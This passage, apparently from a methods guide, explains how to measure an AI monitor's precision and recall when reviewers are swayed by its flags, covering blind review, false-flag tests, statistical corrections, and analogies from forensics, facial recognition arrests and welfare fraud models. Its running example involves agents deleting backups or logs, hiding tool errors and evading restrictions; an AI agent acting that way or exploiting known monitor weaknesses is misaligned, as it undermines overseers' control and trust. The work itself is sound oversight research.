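Four procedures can remove the flag's influence on reviewers or measure it. In blind review, reviewers never see the flag. Reviewers can instead record a judgment before they see the flag, so that it cannot affect that first judgment. The company can also randomly assign which reviewers see the flag, or test reviewers with false flags. These last two procedures do not remove the influence, but they measure it so that the company can correct for it.

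### Blind review of a mixed pile

In blind review, the reviewer doesn't know whether or why the AI monitor flagged a transcript. This requires deleting the monitor's explanations and mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts in random order. If every transcript comes from the monitor's queue, reviewers know that the monitor flagged all of them.

The company already needs to read 2,000 random unflagged transcripts to estimate recall, so it can shuffle them with the 1,590 flagged ones. About 608 of the 3,590 transcripts, or 17%, would be violations, and the company could use the reviewers' verdicts on this mixed set to estimate both precision and recall.

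*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) used this design to check a detector of "quiet replacements". In a quiet replacement, an AI agent receives a faulty result from a tool and later uses the correct value without re-running the tool or admitting the error. Annotators judged 30 of the 1,020 events the detector had flagged and 30 of 2,148 unflagged events, shuffled together with the flags hidden. Each unflagged event in the sample represented about 72 events, so a few judgments could change the recall estimate substantially. One annotator marked ten unflagged events as quiet replacements, but in eight of them the agent had re-run the identical call, which the definition excludes. Without those eight, the detector's estimated recall was 83%.

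Other information should be hidden from reviewers along with the flag. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also withheld the AI judge's rationale, a separate automatic score, and the name of the model that had produced each item. The judge had passed half of the 100 items, and the annotators agreed with it on 91. In a similar check of 450 answers, *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found 93% agreement. In the 31 disagreements, the judge had passed 22 wrong answers and failed 9 right ones.

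The main drawback of blind review is the extra time it takes. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) had two annotators label the emotions in short texts, first with an AI's labels in view and then without them. Hiding the labels lowered agreement only slightly but lengthened the work by about half, so the team went back to showing them. By contrast, Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions saved their annotators no time. Blind review of a long transcript is probably slow, because the reviewer has to search for the step that a flag would have pointed to.

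Blinded material can also reveal what it is meant to hide. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a test of coding agents in which the author scored 687 messages from tables that hid which agent and experimental condition each came from. Twenty-one messages mentioned a rules file that gave the condition away, and the author marked them as not blind. A bigger problem was that the first pass asked only about behaviours that an automatic detector had provisionally flagged, so every question revealed a flag and behaviours the detector had missed were left out. The author made further passes to fix this, some of them after opening the key to the hidden labels.

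A company can look for leaks by asking reviewers to guess which transcripts the monitor flagged and to explain their guesses. Reviewers will do better than chance even if the blinding is perfect, because flagged transcripts contain more violations. Their explanations are therefore more informative than their accuracy. "It was in the format the monitor exports" indicates a leak, while "the agent deleted the logs" only shows that the reviewer noticed a violation.

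Reviewers who don't see the AI's flags can still be wrong. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), annotators read conversations between AI agents without seeing an AI scorer's labels. They confirmed 77% of its flags for attempted persuasion but only 43% for refusal. However, two annotators who read the same conversation agreed only 68% of the time, less often than either agreed with the scorer, so some of the rejected flags were probably correct.

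### A published blind audit

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 chatbot conversations for users abusing the AI. They used word patterns to flag possible abuse and an AI judge to decide whether a sample of the flags was right. To check the judge, one of the three researchers relabelled 107 items without seeing its verdicts. Agreement ranged from 83% to 100% across four tasks.

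In the largest task, the judge and the human agreed on 91% of 55 messages flagged for profanity. But the human counted only 9 of the 55 as genuine abuse, so a judge that rejected every message would have agreed with the human on 84%. The reported counts imply that the judge recognised five of the nine. An audit, like an evaluation of the monitor, should therefore report precision and recall as well as agreement.

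A more serious weakness, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, was that they audited the first rows of each file instead of a random sample. One file was sorted by category, so the audit covered only profanity, one of eight kinds of abuse. It did not test the judge on jailbreak attempts or sexual coercion, the two most common kinds after correction for false flags. Another file's first rows were unrepresentative because they contained too many true cases. Random sampling would have avoided both problems without any extra reading.

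*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) checked an AI judge of corrupt behaviour in simulated governments on 200 segments drawn at random, regardless of the judge's label. At least three people who couldn't see that label rated each segment. The judge's precision was 0.82 and its recall was 0.74. A uniform draw of 200 works when the behaviour is fairly common, but in the running example it would contain about two violations.

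### A judgment recorded before the flag appears

A cheaper procedure uses one reviewer, who reads the transcript and records a verdict before seeing the flag. The software locks that verdict and then shows the flag, after which the reviewer can record a second verdict. Forensic laboratories call a similar practice sequential unmasking.

The company can use the first verdict to score the monitor and the second to decide what to do about the transcript. It then still benefits when a flag draws attention to a real violation, and it learns how often each reviewer changes their mind and in which direction. Baltay and colleagues' students worked in this order.

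As in that experiment, the number of changed verdicts will probably understate the influence of an ordinary flag. The first verdict can also be less reliable, because a reviewer who expects help in a moment may skim, and one who has worked with the monitor for months may have learned to look for whatever it usually flags. The pile still needs unflagged transcripts, or the reviewer will know from the start that a flag is coming.

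### Showing the flag to some reviewers and not others

Random assignment, which Schroeder and colleagues used, measures the flag's influence without requiring anyone to change their mind. The company could randomly split 400 flagged transcripts between two groups of reviewers. One group would see the flags, and the other would read its half without them, mixed with unflagged transcripts. The company would expect confirmation rates of about 61.5% with the flags and 27.7% without them. The margin of error on that 34-point gap would be about nine points, so 400 transcripts are more than enough to detect an influence this large.

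That margin measures the flag's influence accurately only if the two groups of reviewers are equally strict. With three people in each, one unusually lenient reviewer could produce much of the margin. Swapping the groups halfway through helps, though reviewers may then carry over what they learned from the flags. Reviewers also shouldn't discuss cases until the experiment is over.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) shows why such a comparison is needed. One of its authors checked an AI judge's decisions while able to see the judge's label, and accepted all but one of 719, an ambiguous blank answer. A second AI judge, which had less information about the experiment, agreed with the first on only 90% of 1,799 decisions. If the second judge was right in even a third of the disagreements, the human should have rejected about 23 decisions. But the second judge may have been the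 one making mistakes. A second person checking the same decisions without the label would have helped to settle the question.

Random assignment shows how much the flag changes verdicts on average, but not how many of those changes are mistakes, because nobody knows the right answers.

### False-flag tests

In a false-flag test, the evaluator gives reviewers cases known to be clean and presents them as flagged by the AI. The share that reviewers confirm is an estimate of *f*, the false-flag acceptance rate.

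The company might take 200 transcripts that thorough investigation has cleared, attach an explanation in the monitor's usual style to each, and mix them into the queue. This adds 13% to the reviewers' reading. The reviewers should know that the company runs such tests but not which flags are tests. A coordinator keeps the list and withdraws each test flag before anyone acts on it. Because the reviewers otherwise work as usual, the result applies to the conditions that produced the 61.5%.

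A matching test with known violations estimates *s*, the share of true flags that reviewers confirm. The company can then correct its confirmation rate.

### Deriving the correction

Let *p* be the monitor's true precision and *q* the confirmation rate. A flag is true with probability *p*, and reviewers confirm true flags at rate *s*. It is false with probability 1 − *p*, and reviewers confirm false flags at rate *f*. The confirmation rate is the sum of the two:

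q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for *p* gives the true precision:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with the reviewer as the imperfect test. If *q* is 61.5% and *s* is 97%, precision is 63% when *f* is 0, 54% when *f* is 20%, and 38% when *f* is 40%.

Without a false-flag test, the company knows only that *f* is at most 61.5%, because a higher *f* would have led reviewers to confirm more flags than they did. Precision could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 63%.

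Blind verdicts need the same correction, using the blind reviewers' own error rates. In the example, they confirmed 70% of true flags and 2% of false ones, or 27.7% of all flags. The formula gives (27.7 − 2) / (70 − 2), or 38%, which is correct. Blinding removed the flag's influence on the reviewers, and the formula corrected for the violations they missed.

Dividing the confirmation rate by the true precision gives the inflation factor:

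q / p = s + f(1 − p) / p

The table shows its size when reviewers confirm 97% of true flags and 40% of false ones.

| True precision | Confirmation rate | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 74.2% | 1.2 |
| 37.7% | 61.5% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 51.4% | 2.6 |
| 5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |

Confirmation rates are most inflated for the weakest monitors, because more of their flags are false and reviewers accept some of those. A monitor whose flags are wrong 19 times out of 20 still has 43% of them confirmed. The best monitor in the table is 18 times as precise as the worst, but its confirmation rate is only about twice as high.

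### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Suppose reviewers accept 80 of the 200 false flags. The estimate of *f* is then 40%, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 47%. Putting those limits into the formula gives a precision between about 29% and 44%. With 800 false flags, the precision range would shrink to between 34% and 41%, but the company would have to add one test flag for every two real ones.

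An error in *s* matters less here. If reviewers confirm 92% of true flags instead of 97%, corrected precision rises from 38% to 41%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the test cases between the two error rates to make the interval as narrow as possible. By the same reasoning, a company that can include 240 test flags should make about 200 of them false and 40 true.

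*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how imprecise a corrected estimate can be when the error rates come from a small sample. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's false-positive rate, which an earlier study had estimated from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

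Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the common practice of treating the error rates as exactly known and warn that the correction often gives negative estimates. If the company's reviewers had confirmed 35% of the flags on real cases and 40% of the false flags in the test, the estimated precision would be −9%. Chance can produce a negative estimate when the samples are small. Otherwise, as Edwards and colleagues explain, it suggests that the error rates measured in the test don't apply to the real cases.

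The correction is also unstable when reviewers barely distinguish true flags from false ones, because it divides by *s* − *f*. In the running example, this difference is 0.57, so a one-point error in the confirmation rate shifts the precision estimate by about two points. If reviewers accepted 80% of false flags, the difference would be 0.17 and the same error would shift the estimate by about six points.

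Reusing old error rates is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied AI judges that marked other models' answers to exam questions. For one judge marking biology answers, the equivalent of *s* − *f* was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on just one model's answers could rank the worse model first with high confidence.

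The company would run this risk if it replaced its monitor with one that is equally precise but writes more persuasive explanations. Suppose reviewers accept 50% of the new monitor's false flags, which makes its confirmation rate 67.7%. If the company still used the old *f* of 40% to correct that rate, it would estimate the monitor's precision at 49% instead of the actual 38%, and would mistake more persuasive explanations for higher precision. The company therefore has to repeat the false-flag test whenever the monitor's explanations change.

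### Making the false flags realistic

Attaching a stock accusation to randomly chosen clean transcripts is the easiest way to build a false-flag test, but it is likely to underestimate how often reviewers accept the monitor's real false flags. Reviewers will dismiss most of these fake flags, since nothing in a routine data-cleaning job looks like sabotage. The monitor's real false flags are on clean transcripts it classified as suspicious, and many of those will look suspicious to a person too. If reviewers accept only 15% of the fake flags, the formula gives a precision of 57%, far above the true 38%.

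The most realistic test cases are false flags that the monitor raised and a thorough investigation later cleared, given to reviewers who haven't seen them. Even these may be a little too easy to reject and so understate *f*, because the cases that investigators can clear with certainty tend to be less ambiguous. Reviewers can also be given known clean transcripts that scored just below the monitor's threshold, with explanations written by the monitor itself. Asking a stronger model for the most convincing accusation it can devise would overstate *f*.

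False flags on real people are unacceptable in policing or welfare. A police officer who believes one may stop and search someone, and a caseworker may suspend a benefit or open an investigation into a family. Even if a coordinator steps in quickly, the accusation can stay in a file or in the official's memory. An agency can use invented cases in a training exercise instead, but staff who know about the exercise may be more careful than usual, which would make *f* look too low.

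Researchers can sometimes learn from unplanned errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a tool that scored calls about possible child neglect or abuse, to help call workers decide which to investigate. A glitch had caused it to display some wrong scores, and the workers were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. This is encouraging, but the workers could look up the correct information about a family's history in another system, and the tool gave them only a score, which is easier to resist than a written argument.

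### Fillers in forensic comparison

Forensic examiners face a similar problem. An examiner usually compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's, knowing that the police suspect that person. Quigley-McBride and Wells (2017), in *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination*, tested an "evidence lineup", which adds fillers (prints known not to match) and doesn't reveal which print is the suspect's. A match to a filler is a known mistake, so counting these matches over many cases also gives an error rate.

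*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) compared the two methods in a study of 347 undergraduates. Some saw only the suspect's print, and others saw it among three fillers.

| Judgment | Suspect's print alone | With three fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Matched a guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Correctly reported no match | 64.3% | 26.7% |

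The fillers protected innocent suspects by drawing false matches away from them, not by making participants more cautious. When no print matched, the total rate of false matches doubled to 73%, but participants picked a filler 60% of the time, which harmed no one. A match to the suspect became stronger evidence of guilt, but a report of no match became weaker evidence of innocence. Participants were more overconfident with fillers, even though they learned of their mistake every time they chose one. A second experiment with 105 forensic science students gave similar results. Almost none of the students had worked as examiners, and professionals might do better.

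Accuracy probably fell because choosing among four similar prints is harder than judging one. A company should therefore not hand reviewers four transcripts and ask which one the monitor flagged. The paper describes an alternative proposed by Guyll and Madon, in which a go-between gives the examiner the real pair of prints and a mock pair with a known answer, without saying which is which. The examiner judges each pair separately, so the mock pair doesn't make the real one harder. Nobody had tested this method when the paper appeared, but scattering false flags through a review queue follows the same principle.

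### Separating persuasion from learning

The company can use *s* and *f* to estimate how many of its confirmed flags are wrong, but not which ones. To find those, it can compare the verdicts of blind and informed reviewers on the same flagged transcripts and send the disagreements to adjudicators, who examine the evidence without knowing who reached which verdict.

In the running example, the informed reviewers confirmed 538 more flags than the blind ones. Suppose they also confirmed every flag the blind reviewers did, and the adjudicators judge the 538 disputed flags perfectly. The adjudicators then uphold 162 and reject 376, which leaves 602 confirmed flags out of 1,590. That is a precision of 37.9%, almost exactly the true value. The small error remains because nobody re-examined the flags both groups agreed on. Both groups confirmed 20 clean transcripts and rejected 18 violations. These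 errors nearly cancel here but may not elsewhere, so the adjudicators should also review a random sample of the agreed cases.

Hiding the source takes some care because adjudicators who receive only the transcript may overlook the same violations as the blind reviewers, while the monitor's explanation may persuade them as well. The coordinator can instead turn each dispute into a neutral question, such as whether the agent had permission to delete a particular backup, and give the reasons on both sides in the same format. Some questions should have the answer "yes" and others "no", so that the coordinator can identify an adjudicator who always agrees with the accusation.

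Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used a procedure like this for two AI systems that check medical notes for missing facts. They selected ten notes on which the systems disagreed and asked a physician whether a particular fact was in the note. The physician did not know which system had given which answer, or whether anyone had edited the note. The physician agreed with the same system all ten times. The fact was missing in seven cases and present in three, so agreeing with every flag would not have produced this result.

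Ten cases is a small sample, and the physician was one of the authors and had helped design the systems. In two of the ten, the losing system might have been objecting to something else in the note. Fox and colleagues do separate "measurement", where the AI's verdict is hidden, from "endorsement", where it is shown. The physician endorsed all 24 items when the verdict was shown, but matched the AI on only 14 of 20 facts when grading their seriousness without seeing its grades. Because the tasks were different, the gap doesn't measure how much the AI's verdicts swayed the physician, but the endorsements are weaker evidence than the blind grades.

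Adjudicators also need the written rule that defines a violation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) had a person check AI judges blind, and one disagreement was about what counted as editing files. The reviewer had ignored edits that seemed immaterial, but the rule covered editing, creating or deleting any files while answering. The paper concluded that the judge was right, and the rule's wording supports this, but whoever decided presumably knew which verdict was the AI's. The same conclusion would have been more convincing from an adjudicator given the rule and two unlabelled verdicts.

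## Investigating flagged and unflagged cases equally hard

The audit in the running example put the monitor's recall at about 60%, assuming reviewers would catch all eight violations among the 2,000 unflagged transcripts. Reviewers may miss some, because someone on their 400th unflagged transcript has nothing particular to look for. Checking flagged transcripts more thoroughly than unflagged ones is called differential verification, and it can change estimated recall substantially.

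Suppose the audit catches only 40% of the violations in its sample, while the investigation of flags still catches all 600. The auditors will find about 3 violations instead of 8, which scales up to about 160 missed violations instead of 400. Estimated recall rises from 60% to about 79% (600 of 760). If the auditors catch only 10%, estimated recall rises to 94%. A reader of the audit report would have little reason to suspect the estimate, since the sample is random and fairly large.

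The size of the error depends on how thorough each check is. Let *d₁* be the share of violations that reviewers detect among flagged cases, and *d₀* the share they detect among unflagged ones. Then:

measured (caught ÷ missed) = true (caught ÷ missed) × (d₁ ÷ d₀)

In the example, 600 ÷ 400 is 1.5 and 100% ÷ 40% is 2.5. The company therefore measures 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 violations caught for each one missed, which is a recall of 79%.

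The recall estimate depends only on the ratio of *d₁* to *d₀*, so two equally shallow checks give the right recall. If reviewers also found just 40% of the violations among the flagged cases, they would count 240 flagged violations and 160 unflagged ones, and estimated recall would again be 60%. But precision would appear to be 15% (240 of 1,590), and the recall estimate would be very uncertain. With only three violations found in the audit, its 95% interval would run from about 36% to 89%.

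Investigating unflagged cases as hard as flagged ones removes only the part of the detection gap that comes from unequal effort. People may still miss a larger share of the violations in unflagged cases, because violations that the monitor missed may also be harder for people to see.

People look harder at what software highlights. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment by Dror and colleagues with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive a list of possible matches ranked by a computer. The researchers shuffled the lists. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

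In some police research on drug use, officers examined people for signs of drugs and predicted which drug each had taken, and a laboratory then checked the predictions. One study was an extreme case of uneven checking. According to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, it tested blood for mescaline only when an officer had predicted mescaline, so it could not show how often officers missed the drug.

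### What medicine has measured

The gap between the two checks is usually smaller in medicine. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots that used angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels, as its definitive test. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had an angiogram. The researchers judged the other 74 to be free of clots because no sign of one appeared during follow-up. If a patient had a small clot that dissolved by itself, the scan would have been counted as correct.

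Lijmer and colleagues found that the diagnostic odds ratio was 2.2 times as high in studies with differential verification, which is equivalent to raising a test's sensitivity from 80% to 90% while its specificity stays at 90%. Their study and one by Rutjes and colleagues both found a smaller increase where readers knew a result they should not have known, so unequal checking may be the larger problem in medicine. The shallow audit in the running example multiplies the monitor's odds ratio by 2.5, well within the range that Lijmer and colleagues found plausible.

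*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that the direction of the bias can vary, so it does not always favour the test. A hurried auditor may raise false alarms as well as overlook violations, and in the running example a 1% false-alarm rate halved estimated recall.

### Faults that any long search turns up

Unequal effort also distorts precision if "confirmed" means that investigators found something wrong. Suppose each hour of searching has a 5% chance of turning up some reportable fault in any transcript, such as a skipped test or an unlogged command. Investigators who search for six hours will then find a fault in about 26% of transcripts. If they spend six hours on each flagged transcript and one hour on each unflagged one, they will confirm flagged transcripts about five times as often, even if the monitor flags at random.

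Suppose a deep search finds some reportable fault in 25% of all the company's transcripts. A monitor that flagged 1,590 transcripts at random would still have about 398 of its flags confirmed (25%), although only about 16 of the 1,590 would be on real violations.

The company's actual monitor does better. Investigators confirm its 600 true flags and find an incidental fault in about 240 of the 990 clean transcripts it flagged, so its confirmation rate is 53%, which overstates its precision of 37.7%. The confirmation rate also makes the monitor look only about twice as good as chance, although violations are nearly 38 times as common among its flags as among all transcripts.

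With the random rate *b* in hand, the company can remove most of the inflation. If *q* is the confirmation rate and investigators confirm every true flag, then:

p ≈ (q − b) / (1 − b)

This gives (53 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 37%. The same correction is used for false-flag tests, with *f* where the random rate is here. It works only if clean transcripts that the monitor flags contain about as many incidental faults as other transcripts do. Flagged ones may contain more, since a monitor probably tends to flag long and messy transcripts. The estimate would then still be too high.

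### Making the search equal

The calculations above suggest three rules for the company.

Investigators should decide what counts as confirmation before anyone opens a transcript. The rule should name a specific violation, such as "The agent deleted files outside its assigned folder without permission", rather than "something reportable". Investigators should confirm a flag only if they find the violation it describes, and record anything else separately. In the example, this excludes the 240 incidental faults and brings the confirmation rate back to 37.7%.

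Every transcript should get the same time and tools. If investigators can read server logs for flagged transcripts, they need them for unflagged ones too. They also need the same stopping rule for both, because it is tempting to keep investigating a flagged transcript until something turns up. Equal treatment is much easier if the investigators don't know which transcripts were flagged.

Finally, investigators should search randomly chosen transcripts as deeply as flagged ones. The company can make time for this by deeply searching only a sample of the flags. Investigating 200 random flags and 200 random transcripts would take a quarter of the work of investigating all 1,590 flags, and would measure the confirmation rate to within about seven percentage points and the baseline to within about six. The company would still need the larger audit to estimate recall, because 200 random transcripts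 would contain too few violations.

### Facial recognition and the photo lineup

In police work, a check on facial recognition software can seem independent of the software and still favour the person the software picked out. The software compares a picture of an unknown offender, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and lists the most similar faces. An examiner picks one, and police may then show that person's photo to a witness. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for US judges, describes the usual procedure, in which the witness sees one photo of the suspect and five of fillers, who are people known to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, police seem to have two pieces of evidence, the facial recognition match and the witness's identification.

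The software's match and the witness's identification both depend on the same resemblance. The software searched a large database for a face like the offender's, so when it is wrong, it has usually found an innocent lookalike. The manual recommends choosing lineup fillers who fit the witness's description, but someone who fits "mid-twenties, brown hair, goatee" will rarely look as much like the offender as a face the software picked.

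In *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, the psychologist Ryan Fitzgerald (2026) contrasts facial recognition with fingerprints. Investigators wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to a bombing in Madrid through a print. His face had no reason to resemble the real bomber's, so a witness who picked him from a lineup would have added new evidence. More witnesses don't solve the problem when the suspect is a lookalike. Five victims identified Thomas Haynesworth, one on the street and four in lineups, but he was innocent.

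The fillers in a lineup act as a baseline because the witness examines them in the same way as the suspect. Fitzgerald cites field studies with a combined sample of 6,734, in which witnesses picked a filler 24% of the time, or about 5% for each of five fillers. An innocent suspect who looked no more like the offender than the fillers did would be picked about as often as any one filler.

Suppose police run lineups for 100 matches, half of them wrong, and witnesses pick 40% of the guilty suspects, which gives 20 correct identifications. If witnesses pick 5% of the innocent suspects, there are also two or three mistaken identifications, about one in nine of the total. If the innocent suspects are lookalikes and witnesses pick 20% of them, there are ten mistaken identifications, or one in three. Of these rates, only the 5% comes from data. A police force that judged its software by lineup results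 would see more confirmations in the second case and conclude that the software was better.

Experiments support parts of this argument. *Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects* tested 8,925 people and found that when a suspect stood out, people were more willing to pick that suspect and worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. The suspects stood out because of distinctive features that were left undisguised, so the experiment did not test a general resemblance found by software.

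The examiner's choice before the lineup can also be influenced. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making*, 149 people compared an offender's photo with three candidates that facial recognition had supposedly found. None was the offender, yet 74% of participants picked one. They rated the candidate with a confidence score of 98 as more similar to the offender than the one with 84 (4.2 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale), although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. The participants were members of the public, and most did badly on an attention check. But the paper cites mean error rates of around 30% for professional examiners in simulated searches.

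### Wrongful arrests and the rules that followed

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group that campaigns on the issue, reports a higher figure in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* and attributes at least seven of the arrests to tainted lineups. Neither source gives the total number of arrests that began with a face recognition match, so neither count can be converted into an error rate. Both counts also include only mistakes that someone exposed.

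Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff after false facial recognition matches. According to the ACLU, which represented Williams in a lawsuit, police got each warrant using only the match and a witness's choice from a lineup built around that match. Fitzgerald describes a Detroit case in which the supposed eyewitness was a security guard who had not seen the crime.

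Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, ran grainy surveillance photos through facial recognition, which matched them to Robert Dillon. A restaurant employee then picked his photo from a lineup, and police obtained a warrant. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and that a search of licence-plate scans did not find his car near the scene. Records like these can contradict a false match, but a lineup built around a lookalike is likely to support it. Dillon sued in June 2026.

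Many police forces already have a rule that a match is only a lead. Orlando's rule also requires officers to determine identity themselves. Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong* describes how Orlando officers nevertheless pursued Beau Burgess based on a decades-old mugshot and a hotel employee's choice from a lineup, until the state attorney dropped the case. Such a rule is weak if officers can treat the lineup as their own determination.

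Detroit has a stricter rule. According to Fitzgerald, a 2023 directive bars its officers from arresting anyone based solely on facial recognition and an eyewitness identification. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidance for examiners, similarly proposed that police corroborate a match with more than an eyewitness identification, in a draft open for comment until May 2026.

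Courts have begun to demand corroboration too. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective who had allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective's department already had a policy that matches were only leads. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent cheque, evidence that had nothing to do with his face. The Detroit rule requires more than just corroboration, which an ordinary lineup might provide.

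### A random control group for benefit fraud

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks its fraud model in a way that avoids several of these problems. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. A model scores these requests for fraud risk, and staff review the high-risk ones and decide whether to pay.

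DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, explains that staff receive a random sample of requests the model rated low-risk along with those it flagged. They do not see the risk ratings or know which requests the model flagged, so they have no reason to investigate those harder unless the requests themselves look suspicious.

From April 2024 to March 2025, DWP staff judged requests that the model flagged as high-risk to be fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample. This is much better evidence than a confirmation rate alone, because a model that flagged requests at random would have a ratio of about 1, however readily staff found fraud.

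DWP does not give the two shares behind the ratio. If staff refused 2% of the random sample, they refused about 6% of the model's referrals, and if they refused 20% of the sample, they refused 58% of the referrals. A claimant whose payment was held up by a referral would be much less likely to have the claim refused in the first case than in the second.

The make-up of the random sample is also unclear. DWP says that the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If staff refuse 10% of the high-risk half and none of the low-risk half, they refuse 5% of the whole sample, and the model scores 2, the highest score possible with an equal split. To get 2.9, DWP must have weighted the results or mixed the sample in some other way, but it does not explain how. If it weighted the results to represent all requests, the 2.9 is a fair comparison with chance.

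In that case, the ratio would also give recall to anyone who knew how many requests the model flags:

recall = share of cases flagged × (precision ÷ share of all cases with the problem)

The running example's monitor flags 1.59% of transcripts, and violations are 37.7 times as common among those as overall, so it catches 60% of violations. If DWP's model flagged 5% of requests, a ratio of 2.9 would mean it caught about 15% of the fraud that staff would recognise. The department withheld the scale of the model's use from its December 2025 record, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

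Equal checking also can't correct errors in the verdicts used to score the model. DWP counts a referral as correct when staff refuse payment, but some of those refused may be honest. If staff wrongly refuse certain kinds of claimant, and the model flags those claimants more often, the mistakes will raise its score.

The overall figure also doesn't show differences between groups. People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have their request referred, but their referrals were 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and decided to retrain it.

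A model can perform better than chance and still have little effect. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a DWP letter saying that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 refused requests. According to the letter, wider improvements in fraud controls prevented considerably more fraud.

DWP is testing an AI model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November. Reviewing a whole claim gives staff more places to find an error than checking one request for an advance, so they may find errors in a large share of even randomly chosen claims. A random control group will be at least as necessary for these reviews as for advances.

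## When acting on a flag changes the outcome or retrains the AI

Blind review and equal checking stop a flag from distorting what reviewers conclude, but they don't help if someone has already acted on the flag and changed the outcome.

Suppose a monitor flags an agent as about to delete a backup. If the flag persuades a reviewer that a harmless command was sabotage, someone who had not seen the flag might have judged correctly. But if the company stops the agent in time, every careful reviewer will correctly report that the backup is intact, whether or not they saw the flag. Their reports provide no evidence about what the agent would have done if it had not been stopped.

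The monitor in the running example reads transcripts after the agents have finished, so its flags can't change the conduct they describe. A flag can change the outcome if the monitor can interrupt the agent, and so can any prediction of something people can then prevent or bring about. Even a monitor that reads finished transcripts has a related problem if the company retrains it on the flags its reviewers confirm.

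### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating flags

A flag is self-fulfilling if acting on it brings about what it predicted, as when doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient not to recover. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that the decision can be reasonable even though it hides any mistake in the prognosis.

A company can produce the same effect by cutting a flagged agent's permissions. The agent may then look for a way around the restriction to finish its task, and reviewers will record this as an attempt to evade controls.

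A flag is self-defeating when acting on it prevents the outcome it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, the patient's blood pressure remains stable, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

Suppose the company in the running example lets its monitor pause agents, and pausing prevents 450 of the 600 violations it flags. If the company counts only violations that took place, the monitor's measured precision and recall fall as pauses prevent more violations. Here, precision falls from 37.7% to 9.4% (150 of 1,590), and recall falls from 60% to 27% (150 of 550).

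Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using simulations of a hospital model whose true accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured recall was off by about 40% of its true value and measured precision by about 65%. A hospital that relied on those figures might retire a model because its alerts had led to treatment that saved patients.

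### A harmful model that stays accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a self-fulfilling model can do harm while its measured accuracy improves. In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. It then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because they have a good prognosis, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours.

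The following numbers are invented. The hospital has 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
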